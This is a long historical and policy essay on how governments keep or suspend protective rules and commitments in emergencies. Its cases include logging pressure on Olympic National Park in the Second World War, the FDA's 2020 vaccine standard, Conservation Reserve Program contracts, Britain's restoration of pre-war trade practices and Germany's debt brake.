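The first demand concerned land outside the park. In 1935 Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary and head of public works, had allotted $1.75 million to buy two tracts for a scenic parkway. The Queets Corridor followed a river from the park to the Pacific, and the Ocean Strip ran north along the coast. The Service's war report gives estimates for both tracts, before and after the government scaled back its plans. A board foot is a piece of timber one foot square and an inch thick.

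| Tract | Acres first planned | Sitka spruce, million board feet | Acres after reduction | Sitka spruce, million board feet | Of which first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queets Corridor | 13,353 | 51.6 | 11,731 | 39.7 | 6.0 |
| Ocean Strip | 37,007 | 75.1 | 33,071 | 57.9 | 12.3 |

In May 1940 the Polson Logging Company, which owned part of the corridor and was cutting spruce there partly for Britain and France, asked to continue. Two government foresters studied the question for two weeks. The government then dropped some of the spruce land from its purchase plan and let owners keep logging on other tracts it was acquiring. The war report attributes the reduction to a lack of money, but the National Park Service's later history calls it a means of "evading the issue" of whether to take timber from a park.

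In November 1941, Drury said he would accept selective cutting in the two tracts as a last resort, if somebody could show an immediate public necessity rather than the convenience of particular companies. He would resist any law to allow logging in the park, and he wanted the government to look into Alaska's spruce at once.

On 20 January 1943 F. H. Brundage, the War Production Board's timber administrator for the West, asked the Interior Department to open the Hoh and Bogachiel valleys, inside the park, to logging. Two weeks later the Service sold 3 million board feet of spruce and 800,000 of Douglas fir from the Queets Corridor, hoping to relieve the pressure. The buyer could take only selected trees and had to leave a screen of forest along the road. The spruce amounted to about 8% of the estimate for the reduced corridor, and delays later cut the sale by about a million board feet. The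 Service admitted that it was sacrificing part of the parkway's value.

Drury faced more demands in May, when he met business groups in two towns on the peninsula. In Port Angeles, the chamber of commerce wanted to transfer some of the park's western valleys to the national forest, where companies could log them. In Aberdeen, letters from local interests showed that they wanted nearly the whole park opened to logging, for every kind of tree, so that their mills would have work after the war. Drury told both meetings that he had come to discuss only war needs. Representative Henry Jackson set the same limit in July, when he chaired House subcommittee hearings in Seattle. He told witnesses that Ickes would release any timber that the war required and no other source could supply, but that the subcommittee had no authority to consider the mills' peacetime needs.

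Meanwhile the Service checked the claim that the spruce was needed. Its staff visited aircraft factories near Chicago and a government laboratory in Wisconsin that tested substitutes for spruce. They obtained the Army's and Navy's confidential estimates, which varied greatly from month to month. They could not find out how much spruce Canada was sending to Britain, because the Canadian government treated the figures as a war secret. For all they knew, British Columbia was saving its forests while Washington State cut down its own. In August 1943 the trade press reported that Canadian production had greatly increased.

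On 14 September Ickes sent Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, a letter listing eight measures that might ease the shortage without logging in the park. Nelson withdrew the request nine days later but left open renewing it if unforeseen conditions arose. In October his lumber director told Congress that the war did not need spruce from the park.

### Why the park escaped

The trees may have been saved because the spruce shortage eased, rather than because the agency asked about alternatives. The lumber director explained that the armed forces had abandoned a wooden cargo plane, the C-76, and changed the design of other aircraft, and that factories had more aluminium. Alaska and British Columbia were also producing more spruce. On this account, the trees would have been saved even if the agency had never answered the letter.

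But loggers would have cut the valleys in the eight months between Brundage's request and Nelson's withdrawal. The burden of proof gave the Service a respectable reason to wait while the demand faded. The wait seems to have done the war effort little harm. Brundage and William Greeley, who managed the West Coast lumber industry's association, had no reason to flatter the Service, yet both told it that the lack of logging in the park had not delayed the war programme so far, although they expected that the park would have to give up some spruce eventually.

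Ickes's backing also mattered, since Drury could hardly have refused the War Production Board on his own authority. When the Service faced a similar demand in 1918, the secretary was willing to let cattle in, and they were admitted. Ickes's support had limits, however, and early in the war he had authorised salt mining in Death Valley and tungsten mining in Yosemite.

The strongest rival explanation is that the law protected the park's spruce. Under the same secretary, the same agency applied the same test to spruce in the corridor and in the park, but sold only the corridor spruce. The main difference was that a statute forbade commercial timber sales in national parks but not in the corridor. Drury's questions could slow a request in either place, but applicants for park timber would also have had to find a legal way around the statute. The comparison may exaggerate the statute's own effect,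 because the Service sold corridor timber partly to protect the park.

The three explanations fit together. The statute and Ickes kept approval from being automatic, the questions delayed the decision, and aluminium and Canadian timber then removed the need for the park's spruce. If the shortage had lasted another year, the park would probably have lost trees. The Service had already decided the order in which it would give up the spruce stands and had asked its lawyers how to authorise the cutting. That preparation made its refusal easier to defend, because nobody could accuse officials of putting scenery ahead of winning the war.

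Greeley disliked having to prove an absolute need for park timber while the country was drafting young men. In 1944 he told Drury that he did not think the park should be sacrosanct. Drury answered, "If it isn't sacrosanct, it shouldn't be in a national park."

An agency that asks for proof also has to expect blame when something goes wrong. At the inquiry into the attack on Pearl Harbor, General George Marshall suggested that the National Park Service had delayed a permit for aircraft detection equipment in Hawaii National Park. The Service checked its files and found that the Army had first raised the idea in July 1940 but did not send plans until late March 1941. The Service approved them on 9 April, and the local commander wrote to thank it for its cooperation. Construction began in July, and the equipment started working in May 1942. The Service conceded that historians would also need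 the Army's files to judge the matter, but without dated letters it could not have answered Marshall.

### Grazing in the Second World War

The Service conceded more on grazing than on logging. By 1942 it already allowed grazing in 43 areas, mostly under permits older than the parks, and was waiting for the permit holders to retire. Ranchers and the War Production Board wanted more grazing. In February 1943 Ickes approved Drury's formula, which allowed at most 28% more cattle and 11% more sheep. It sorted the parks into five groups, ranging from wilderness areas closed to livestock to places, such as some recreation areas, where more animals could graze on more land.

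Accounts of the increase differ. The war report gives a 20.9% rise in the number of animals, while the later history puts the increase at about half of what the formula allowed. In both accounts, the ceiling held and ranchers never used all of it.

Drought in California severely tested the rule in the spring of 1944. The Service provisionally agreed to admit purebred breeding stock for up to two months if the animals would otherwise starve, and 31 ranchers applied. It passed the applications to an outside committee drawn from conservation and outdoor groups, including the Sierra Club, a membership the ranchers could fairly have complained about. The committee looked at the available pasture and markets and found no case for opening the parks, and Ickes refused every application. In June the ranchers' congressman, Clair Engle, introduced a bill to open every national park to grazing until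 six months after the war, "any statute, policy, or regulation to the contrary notwithstanding", but it did not become law.

### Showing that the rule does not cost output

The Service's best argument against the California ranchers was that opening the parks would feed very few of their cattle. Its range surveys found that all the national parks in the state could feed at most 6,000 cattle, fewer than one in 200 of California's 1.4 million. When an agency can show that suspending a rule would add so little to production, it doesn't have to argue that protecting meadows is more important than producing meat.

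British officials had gathered much fuller evidence of this kind during the First World War. The Home Office let munitions factories exceed the legal limits on the hours of women and young people, and trade unions gave up many of their workplace rules on a promise that they would get them back. Seventy-hour weeks and Sunday shifts became common. In September 1915 David Lloyd George, the Minister of Munitions, appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue and efficiency. The committee's most persuasive evidence concerned shell production rather than workers' health.

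The physiologist H. M. Vernon collected the output records of groups of workers, mostly women, who did the same task for months while their factory changed its hours. The tasks included turning aluminium fuse bodies on a lathe and cutting screw threads. He compared each group's hourly and weekly output under longer and shorter schedules. In his best-known case, the women turning fuse bodies went from about 66 hours of actual work a week to fewer than 50, and their total weekly output rose. The improvement took some weeks to appear, so a manager who tried shorter hours for a few days would have seen only lower output.

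The committee recommended ending regular Sunday work and limiting the working week to about 60 hours for women and 65 to 67 for men. The proposals were modest, and the evidence might have supported lower limits.

The economist John Pencavel reanalysed the committee's data a century later in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), fitting curves to the weekly records to see how total output changed with hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56, so their average output per hour was about a fifth lower in the longer week. Pencavel also found that working on Sundays was bad for the week's output.

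The data have weaknesses because nobody assigned hours at random. New workers get faster with practice, so if a factory shortened its hours as the war went on, some of the gain may have come from experience. However, the factories set the hours, so the figures do not simply reflect energetic people choosing to stay late.

Pencavel's curve also limits the case for short hours. It shows that a factory could cut a 70-hour week to 56 with almost no loss of output, but not that it could go from 56 hours to 48 without loss, since workers were still adding something in those hours. An official who defends a rule with output figures has to accept the limit those figures support, even if the rule sets a stricter one. Some rules do reduce output. Keeping loggers out of the Hoh valley meant less spruce, and the Service could argue only that the spruce was available elsewhere.

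An agency needs evidence of how a rule affects output before anyone asks to suspend it, because an official cannot run a six-month study while a factory waits for an answer. The easiest way to get this evidence is to record output routinely wherever the rule applies, and to examine any period when someone relaxed it.

### Publishing the standard before the decision

In 2020 the FDA, the American drug regulator, had to decide what evidence would justify emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine. President Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The agency had already authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients in March, on thin evidence, and withdrawn the authorisation in June. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, announced the emergency use of blood plasma from recovered patients, greatly overstated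 the treatment's benefit, and apologised the next day.

For vaccines, the agency's scientists wanted trials to have followed at least half the participants for at least two months after their final dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, and the extra time would also show whether protection faded immediately. The requirement made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

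In September the FDA sent draft guidance to the White House for clearance. On 23 September Trump told reporters that the White House might or might not approve the guidance, which he called a political move. The White House had still not cleared the draft in early October.

The FDA had to give its outside vaccine advisers briefing papers for their public meeting on 22 October. On 6 October it posted those papers online with the two-month criterion in them. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, and Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job".

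The guidance was not binding, and the health secretary could legally have taken the decision away from the agency, but he would still have needed a company to apply. On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine makers had pledged to seek authorisation only after a large trial, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Once the FDA had published its requirements, a company that applied before meeting them would have publicly broken that pledge, and the advisers would have compared its data with the published figure.

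Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, reached the safety milestone about nine days later, and applied on 20 November. The advisers voted in favour on 10 December, by 17 to 4 with one abstention, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The standard therefore delayed the application by perhaps eleven days, at a time when COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. That delay did real harm, although few doses existed yet. But the Pew Research Center had found that the share of Americans who would take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. A vaccine that half the country refused would have saved fewer lives, so the standard may have served the purpose of producing the vaccine as well as safety. Some advisers thought two months of follow-up was too short, and the agency asked for more before full approval.

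The FDA's handling of hydroxychloroquine and plasma is a useful comparison, since the agency faced the same White House in the same year. It had not published a specific threshold for either treatment beforehand, and both times it gave way to pressure despite thin evidence. The comparison is imperfect because officials accept more risk in treating the sick than in vaccinating healthy people, and because by the autumn the earlier embarrassments had given the FDA's staff more reason to resist. Timing also helped. The FDA published its vaccine figure before anyone had seen the results, so the figure was hard to dismiss as a device to favour or block a particular product. The same figure announced on 10 November would have looked like an attack on Pfizer.

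### Signs that an agency is about to give way

Agencies rarely announce that they are abandoning a rule, so outsiders have to watch for smaller changes. One is a leader who claims more than his staff's evidence supports, as Hahn did over plasma. Another is a willingness to discuss needs unrelated to the emergency. Drury refused to discuss such needs in Port Angeles and Aberdeen, but in 1947 he supported bills to remove 56,000 acres from Olympic National Park. The Service said the change would make a better boundary for administration. According to the Service's later history, its Washington office did not fully know what the land contained. The land included virgin forest along the Bogachiel, one of the valleys the Service had defended in 1943. Drury reversed his position after conservationists protested and he concluded that the timber companies would soon want more.

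An agency that loses staff may be unable to enforce a rule, even if the officials who remain are determined. The National Park Service had 5,963 permanent employees just before Pearl Harbor and 1,573 by mid-1944. The Service's *National Parks’ Homefront Battle* reports that in 1942, crews cutting piles for an Army port crossed the boundary at Glacier Bay in Alaska, where the Service had nobody posted, and felled a virgin stand of trees. No one had applied for permission, so no one had to answer Drury's questions.

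The most telling sign is growth in a minor exception. The law let the Service remove trees from parks to prevent insect damage or clear up after storms. In July 1943 it sold about 2 million board feet of fallen and leaning Douglas fir from inside Olympic National Park. The sale removed a fire hazard and let the Service show goodwill while it was refusing Brundage. But local officials had begun stretching the exception in 1941. The historian Adam Sowards explains in *Olympic National Park's Canonical History* that they needed only to decide that a block of trees might blow down. When a company cleared its own land within the park's boundaries, the neighbouring trees were exposed to the wind, and officials could justify felling those too. One of the officials, Fred Overly, was a former logging engineer who granted requests from his old employer.

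Loggers had taken nearly 11 million board feet from the park in this way by the end of 1948. Overly allowed 7.3 million in 1952 alone and about twice as much the year after. By 1958 the total had reached about 100 million, more than thirty times the amount of spruce in the Queets Corridor sale that Drury had agonised over. Anyone who added up the figures would have seen the problem years earlier. The National Park Service's history gives much of the credit for ending the logging to the park's summer naturalists, who heard visitors' complaints every day and set out to shame their employer into stopping.

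## Contracts and promises of restoration

A commitment is harder to set aside when the government owes it to a particular person, who may be able to sue or may refuse to help the next time the government needs something. When officials let loggers into Olympic National Park, nobody lost anything they personally owned, so nobody had a claim of their own to defend the trees. A policy designer can give someone such a claim by paying for the commitment under a contract, by making it a condition of government purchases, or by getting a promise that the government will later restore whatever it takes.

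### Paying farmers to leave land alone

The US Department of Agriculture runs the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take environmentally sensitive cropland out of production and keep it under grass or trees. The Federal Register's *Conservation Reserve Program* describes contracts of 10 to 15 years that give the farmer an annual rent and help with the cost of planting. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 7. Agriculture § 7.1410.52 Violations* (2025), if the government ends a contract because the farmer broke it, the farmer loses all future rent. The farmer must also refund every payment already received for the land, with interest, and pay liquidated damages, a sum set in advance by the contract.

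The cost of breaking this contract is unusual because it rises every year until the contract expires, when it drops to nothing. A farmer who ploughs early must refund all the rent received. If the rent is $50 an acre a year, a farmer who ploughs after two years owes $100 an acre before interest and damages, and one who ploughs after nine years owes $450.

The contract binds the government less tightly than the farmer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the rent "subject to the availability of funds", so Congress could stop paying. The 2019 edition, which LegalFix reproduces, lets a USDA official end a contract if he decides that the public interest requires it. The department can also excuse a farmer from the refund. In a food shortage, the people who want the land ploughed will ask the government to release the farmer from the contract.

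### Fallow land after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 threatened the exports of two major grain producers. Within weeks, a US senator and several farm groups proposed planting land enrolled in the Conservation Reserve Program (CRP), which then covered about 22 million acres. In a letter that the Senate Agriculture Committee (2022) posted, its senior Republican, John Boozman, suggested a one-time waiver to plant a spring crop on the less sensitive land. On 23 March the National Grain and Feed Association and six other groups, including the American Farm Bureau, asked for permission to plant that land and any prime farmland "without penalty". Their *CRP Letter* pointed out that 26% of the land in the programme's general category had been prime farmland before Congress cut the rents in 2018.

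Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack refused, telling the association that opening the land would bring only "marginal" benefits, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Vilsack rejects requests to open up CRP acreage*. PNW Ag Network's *USDA Doesn’t Intend to Release CRP Acres for Crop Production* adds that he called rapid conversion "clearly unfeasible" and said most of the land was not prime.

In May the department made a much smaller concession, letting farmers in the last year of a contract leave early without refunding their rent, but only after the main nesting season for birds (USDA, 2022). They could then cut hay, graze animals, prepare the ground and sow an autumn crop before 1 October (Rural Radio Network, *Producers can request voluntary CRP termination*, 2022). Contracts on about 3.4 million acres were due to expire that year, so the release covered at most a sixth of the programme.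 It also let farmers start this work only a few months before their contracts would have ended anyway.

The European Union went further. Many farmers who claimed EU subsidies had to grow several crops and set aside part of their arable land for nature, often by leaving it fallow. In March 2022 the European Commission let member states count land as fallow even if farmers had grazed or harvested it, so those farmers kept their subsidies. Officials spoke of 4 million hectares (about 10 million acres). The agriculture commissioner, Janusz Wojciechowski, later admitted that the Commission had acted "in a hurry" and could not yet assess the effects. He thought the true area would be a little smaller. Agence Europe's *European Commission to extend derogations on use of fallow land to 2023* reports that he was already trying to persuade his colleagues to extend the exemption to 2023.

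*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1317* (2022) relaxed two standards that were due to start in 2023, one requiring crop rotation and the other requiring farmers to keep a minimum share of arable land, usually 4%, out of production. The European Commission gave the uncertain world food supply as its reason. The change was agreed in July despite reluctance inside the Commission, notably from its vice-president Frans Timmermans.

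By early 2024 grain was cheap, and the European Commission proposed another exemption because farmers were short of money. *Commission allows derogation from certain agricultural rules* reports that the value of EU cereal production fell from €80.6 billion in 2022 to €58.8 billion in 2023. The Commission wrote in its draft that the exemption "should be limited to claim year 2024". Within months the EU had deleted the 4% minimum share from its law and let countries accept a mixture of crops in place of rotation. In countries that used both exemptions, the 4% rule did not apply in full in any year.

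| | US Conservation Reserve Program | EU fallow-land rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Contracts of 10 to 15 years | Condition of a yearly subsidy |
| Area | About 22 million acres enrolled | About 10 million acres of fallow in 2022 |
| Released in 2022 | Final-year contracts, at most 3.4 million acres | Fallow land generally, wherever the member state agreed |
| When farmers could use it | After the nesting season | During the 2022 claim year |
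| What farmers kept | Rent already paid | The current subsidy |
| Position by the end of 2024 | Contracts still running | Minimum share deleted |

The contracts may not explain the difference between the American and European decisions, since the reasons Vilsack gave concerned the land. Much of the American reserve is poor soil under established grass, which is hard to turn into a wheat field in a few weeks. European fallow often lies among working fields, so farmers can sow it with machinery they are already using nearby. Europe was also nearer the war, and 15 national ministers welcomed Wojciechowski's promise to press for a second year, whereas in Washington one secretary could refuse.

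The contracts probably mattered more to what happened afterwards. European farmers gained a crop from the suspension and gave up nothing, so they had good reason to want it repeated. American farmers who left their contracts early gave up their remaining rent, and some would have preferred a guaranteed income to one good harvest. The form of the two rules also affected how easily officials could change them. The Commission could loosen conditions that, according to 3tres3's *EC* (2024), apply to nearly 90% of EU farmland, and it had to revisit any exemption every claim year. Hoard's Dairyman's *To combat war, USDA releases CRP acres early* counted 558,817 American contracts with 315,295 farmers and expected even the limited release to create a lot of paperwork. When that release ended, every contract with years left to run was still in force, so no vote was needed to restore it.

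### When both parties want to loosen the contract

A contract gives no protection against a change that both sides want. In 2008, when livestock feed was expensive, USDA invited farmers to modify their contracts so that they could cut hay or graze animals on about 24 million acres of the reserve. Farmers could apply from 2 June, and many gladly did.

The National Wildlife Federation and six of its state affiliates were not parties to any of the contracts, so they sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. On 8 July Judge John Coughenour halted the scheme. He found that USDA had acted "arbitrarily, capriciously, and unreasonably" in deciding that the scheme would do no significant harm and needed no full assessment (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Entering Permanent Injunction*,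 2008).

By then farmers had been signing up for five weeks, and some had bought equipment. Judge Coughenour let those with approval go ahead and allowed USDA to process applications already filed. Anyone else had to prove that they had spent $4,500 on preparations before 8 July. He also set autumn deadlines for haying and grazing to end. Land used that year then had to rest for five or ten years, depending on the contract, according to the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Court Order Resolves CRP Dispute*. The Western Producer's *Ruling opens conservation land to haying, livestock grazing* (2008) reports that wildlife groups and cattle producers both claimed victory.

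The ruling may have made USDA more careful in 2022. A drafter could avoid relying on a separate environmental statute by naming a conservation group in the contract as a third party that must consent to any change. After five weeks of sign-ups, the judge had people's investments to weigh against the rule, as happened after five months of pumping in the Sable pipeline case.

### The child-labour clause of 1918

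The Keating-Owen Act, the first federal child labour law in the United States, barred goods from interstate trade if they came from a factory that employed children under 14, or that had 14- and 15-year-olds work at night or for more than eight hours a day. It took effect in September 1917. On 3 June 1918 the Supreme Court struck it down in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* for exceeding Congress's power over commerce (JURIST, *US Supreme Court ruled first federal child labor law unconstitutional*, 2009). Julia Lathrop, who headed the federal Children's Bureau, knew that mills and factories had rehired many of the children they had let go.

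About a month later the War Labor Policies Board, which included every federal department that made or bought supplies, ordered officials to write the standards of the law the Court had struck down into all government contracts, as *Children's Bureau and Child Labor* recounts. The Court had limited what Congress could forbid, but the government could still choose its suppliers and set the terms of purchase. Mobilisation usually weakens protective rules, but it extended this one because the government was now buying enormous quantities and new orders brought more factories under the clause.

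The clause did not cover mills that sold only to civilians, and it lost most of its force when war orders dried up after the Armistice in November, about four months after the board acted. Enforcement depended on purchasing departments, which also wanted their blankets delivered on time. The children working in the mills were not parties to the contract and could not enforce it themselves. Inspectors with no interest in delivery would partly address this, and the Children's Bureau (1921) reported on special inspections of war factories in Connecticut, New Hampshire and New Jersey.

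Congress taxed child labour in 1919, but the Supreme Court struck down the tax three years later. In 1936 Congress put child-labour standards into a permanent statute on federal contracts, two years before it passed a general ban that the courts upheld. A procurement condition can therefore keep a standard in force for federal contractors while its supporters seek a stronger law. Sellers can also impose conditions, as Anthropic did when it limited how the Pentagon could use its AI models.

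### The Treasury Agreement

In early 1915 the British army was short of shells, and ministers partly blamed trade union workshop rules. The rules governed overtime, night work, which trade did which job, and who could run which machine. Most were not statutory. Workers enforced them by refusing to work, so the government needed the unions' consent.

David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, met union leaders at the Treasury on 17 March 1915. Nearly all the large unions except the coal miners' and the railwaymen's agreed to recommend relaxing their work rules. In return, the government would require every war contractor to promise that any departure from pre-war practice "shall only be for the period of the War". Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, set out these terms in a 1919 speech to Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*. In July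 1915 the Munitions of War Act made the concessions compulsory, again limited them to the war, and required employers to record each one. Horne found records of between 30,000 and 40,000 concessions, many of them allowing women to work machines that only men had run before.

Once the war was over, the government had the shells it needed and no longer gained anything from the promise. Kydland and Prescott would expect a government in that position to break its word. Horne himself told the Commons that the country could not let production fall. Another supporter of his Bill thought full restoration would be "disastrous" and hoped the law would soon fall out of use. Parliament still passed the Bill in the summer of 1919.

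The unions' power to strike is the most likely reason. Their membership had roughly doubled since 1914, and they had campaigned for restoration throughout the war. Gerry Rubin's *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989) cites the labour historian G. D. H. Cole, who thought this campaign had persuaded employers to take the easiest course. Ministers also knew they might need the unions again.

One MP asked why Parliament should pass a statute to restore rules that had never been statutory. Horne replied that the government had no other way to compel employers. J. R. Clynes, a Labour member who had been at the Treasury in 1915, said more bluntly that the unions did not trust the employers to restore the rules themselves.

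### What the 1919 Act restored

The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act gave employers two months to restore any practice dropped because of the war, and made them keep it for a year (Hansard (1919)). An employer who refused could be fined £25 a day, which was more than a skilled man earned in a month. Complaints went to the munitions tribunals that had disciplined workers during the war. Under the text printed in *Labour supply and regulation*, an employer had a defence if the union whose practice it was had agreed to change it. The unions could therefore give up a rule in exchange for something they valued more, which is hard to do with an ordinary safety law.

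Cole's account suggests that most engineering employers complied. Rubin cites a history of the Clyde valley, one of the main munitions districts, that counted only 25 complaints there. The figure is hard to interpret, since workers may have seen little point in complaining. One Yorkshire firm, Smith, Barker & Willson, paid a £50 fine after an appeal, equal to the full penalty for two days' refusal. A union accused a Glasgow box maker of keeping women on in men's jobs, but the firm won its case in February 1921.

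Some judges read the Act narrowly. After a Scottish appeal ruling went against the unions, the Ministry of Labour's top official, Sir David Shackleton, wrote that the ruling "certainly is not in harmony with the promises". The union's representative told the tribunal that the men could not follow the legal subtleties and saw only the pledge being broken. But when critics complained that an employer had been fined for hiring disabled ex-servicemen, Horne refused to amend the Act because the government had given its word (Hansard (1920)).

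The Act did not cover industries new to Britain since 1914, and its protection lasted only a year. The unions regained their pre-war bargaining position in 1919, but they then had to defend it in a slump. In 1922 engineering employers locked out their workers in a dispute over management's right to decide matters such as overtime, and the union lost.

### Why Parliament did it again in 1942

In the Second World War the government wanted the same concessions and gave the same pledge. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour and a union leader himself, told the Commons that his Bill followed the precedent of 1919 (Hansard's *Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices*). If Parliament had broken its promise then, he would have had much more trouble getting the unions to accept another. The earlier government may not have set out to earn this trust, but its successor benefited from it.

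The 1942 Act required employers to restore the old practices within two months of the end of the war period and maintain them for 18 months. But it let the Minister of Labour decide when the war period had ended. In December 1946 the minister, George Isaacs, chose a day in December 1947 (Hansard (1946)). The government then postponed the date to the end of 1948 on the advice of a council of employers and unions, as Prime Minister Clement Attlee confirmed (Hansard (1948)). In November 1950 Parliament was still debating a Bill on the subject. One member said that all sides hoped the minister would never have to issue the order, though the House must honour its pledge (Hansard (1950)).

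The union leaders had helped to recommend the delay, and with nearly full employment they had less to fear from unskilled competition than in 1919, so it would be too simple to call the delay a broken promise. But a worker whose leaders were content to wait could do nothing to end the delay.

### What a restoration promise needs

A promise to restore suspended practices is of little use without a record of what they were. British unions recognised this and published a guide to the records in 1916. A year later, official reports on unrest among British workers, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1917) reprinted, discussed the recording of changes as a cause of discontent. Both sides should sign each entry when the suspension starts, because by the end the people who remember the old practice may have left or died, and the employer will have become used to the new one.

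The end date should not depend on someone who benefits from delay. The 1919 Act's timetable ran from the day it passed, while the 1942 Act's depended on a minister's decision. "The end of the war" is a poor end date because fighting can stop years before a treaty or formal declaration. A drafter can instead name a calendar date and require both parties' consent to change it.

The penalty has to exceed what the suspension is worth to whoever profits from it, and it should grow with each day of delay, as the £25 fine did. Collecting the money at the outset is safer still, because a government is more likely to repair a farmer's fences if a court is holding its deposit.

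Somebody with a stake in the old rule also has to be able to bring the case. The unions could do so in 1919, and they could strike if the tribunals failed them. For the town that let army lorries into its park, the clause might read:

> Before the first lorry enters, the clerk and the garrison commander shall sign a description of the path, the drains and the trees. The army shall deposit with the county court the estimated cost of restoring them. It shall finish the work within two months after its permission ends, and shall forfeit a twentieth of the deposit for each week it is late. Any resident may ask the court to order the work.

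### What restoration cannot repair

A promise of restoration cannot reverse every loss. No tribunal in 1919 could restore the health that munition workers had lost working seventy-hour weeks, and Vernon's output figures suggest that the long hours produced few extra shells. A child who left school for a mill in the summer of 1918 did not get those months of schooling back. Grass will regrow on a ploughed reserve, but this does not make up for the breeding season lost by the birds that would have nested there.

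By 1918, many thousands of people who had never served an apprenticeship had learned parts of a craftsman's job. The Act could keep them out of those jobs, but it could not make the skill scarce again, and its scarcity was much of what the old rules had protected.

Restoration can also harm people who had no part in the bargain. One MP said that 792,000 women were working in the affected trades in July 1918, and that only 450,000 of them were directly replacing men. Many were supporting families. Horne answered that the Bill took no woman out of any position she had held before the war, but this did not help women who had entered their trades during it. MPs tried to add a clause stating that no woman should lose work because of her sex, but the Speaker doubted that it was in order because it seemed to contradict the Bill. The unions had given up their rules in return for a clear promise and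 were entitled to have it kept, but nobody had consulted the women in 1915, and much of the harm fell on them four years later.

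## Constitutional limits and the courts

Parliament kept its promise to the unions in 1919, but could lawfully have broken it, because an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. A constitution can, provided that somebody enforces it and that those who want to suspend the commitment lack the votes for an amendment. Enforcement usually falls to judges, who will often rule that an official has claimed a power the law does not give him, but are much more reluctant to rule that an emergency is less serious than he says.

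### Lists of what emergency powers may not touch

Some laws grant a wide emergency power but list what it cannot be used to do. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that do anything an Act of Parliament could do, including suspending other Acts. *Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Section 23* (2004) bars regulations that conscript anyone, ban a strike, alter criminal procedure or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. It also bars them from amending the Human Rights Act or the emergency part of the 2004 Act itself, so ministers cannot use the regulations to remove these limits.

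The Civil Contingencies Bill at first protected only its own emergency provisions from suspension. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2004) records that in committee a Conservative, Oliver Heald, moved to delete the power to suspend other statutes. He failed, but the Bill as passed also protected the Human Rights Act. Ministers could still suspend any other statute, including those on factory safety and clean water. *Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2* (2004) requires only that a minister be satisfied that the emergency regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and ministers need Parliament's approval for each extension, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*.

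The list of restrictions in section 23 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 binds ministers but not Parliament. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had Parliament pass a new Act within a week instead of using the 2004 Act, and section 23 did not apply to the new one.

Two human rights treaties list rights that the states that join them may not suspend, even in an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state derogate from (suspend) many of its duties in a proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Under Article 4(2), no state may suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, freedom of thought and religion, or the right to recognition as a person before the law. Nor may it imprison people merely for failing to fulfil a contract, or punish them for acts that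 were legal when they did them. Article 15(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights has a shorter list, which covers the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment.

The drafters worded these lists narrowly. Both include the ban on slavery but not the ban on forced labour, so neither would stop a government from ordering people to work in a munitions factory.

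Environmental and safety rules rarely appear on lists of protections that governments may not suspend in an emergency. One reason is that states agreed the European Convention in 1950 and the Covenant in 1966, before most modern environmental law, though the British list of 2004 omits such rules too. Another is that governments set pollution limits by weighing health against cost, and an emergency can change the right balance, whereas they can obey a ban on torture simply by not torturing anyone. A flooded city may have to pump raw sewage into a river to keep its hospital open, so a sensible legislature will not promise never to allow it. A drafter who wants a safety rule on such a list should therefore propose only the part whose breach would be irreversible, such as a ban on driving a species to extinction.

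Safety rules get some indirect protection. The Covenant's article on torture also forbids medical experiments without consent, a ban close to the rule on giving investigational drugs to soldiers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by ignoring a known methane hazard at a rubbish tip, where an explosion killed 39 people. A government that dropped every rule on storing explosives beside a housing estate might face a similar claim, even in an emergency.

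### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution, which limits the federal government's new debt to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted for the business cycle. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, may vote to exceed the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency that is beyond the government's control and substantially harms the state's finances.

In April 2021 the Bundestag declared the pandemic such an emergency and authorised another €60 billion of borrowing, which the government did not need in the end. In February 2022, after the budget year had ended, a new law moved the unused authority into a climate fund for spending in later years. The debt would still count towards 2021, a year when the limit was not in force. The government argued that investment in climate protection and digital technology would help the economy recover from the pandemic.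 Members of the opposition Christian Democrats challenged the law, and the court struck it down in November 2023.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three reasons for its ruling, each sufficient alone. The government had not shown a factual link between the emergency and the spending. It had used an emergency in one year to justify borrowing in later years. And parliament had passed a supplementary budget for a year that was already over. The last two reasons depend on dates, but the first required more judgement. The court accepted that the pandemic was an emergency and did not ask whether the borrowing was proportionate. It said parliament has wide discretion in choosing its response, but less as the original event recedes and as parliament uses the exception again.

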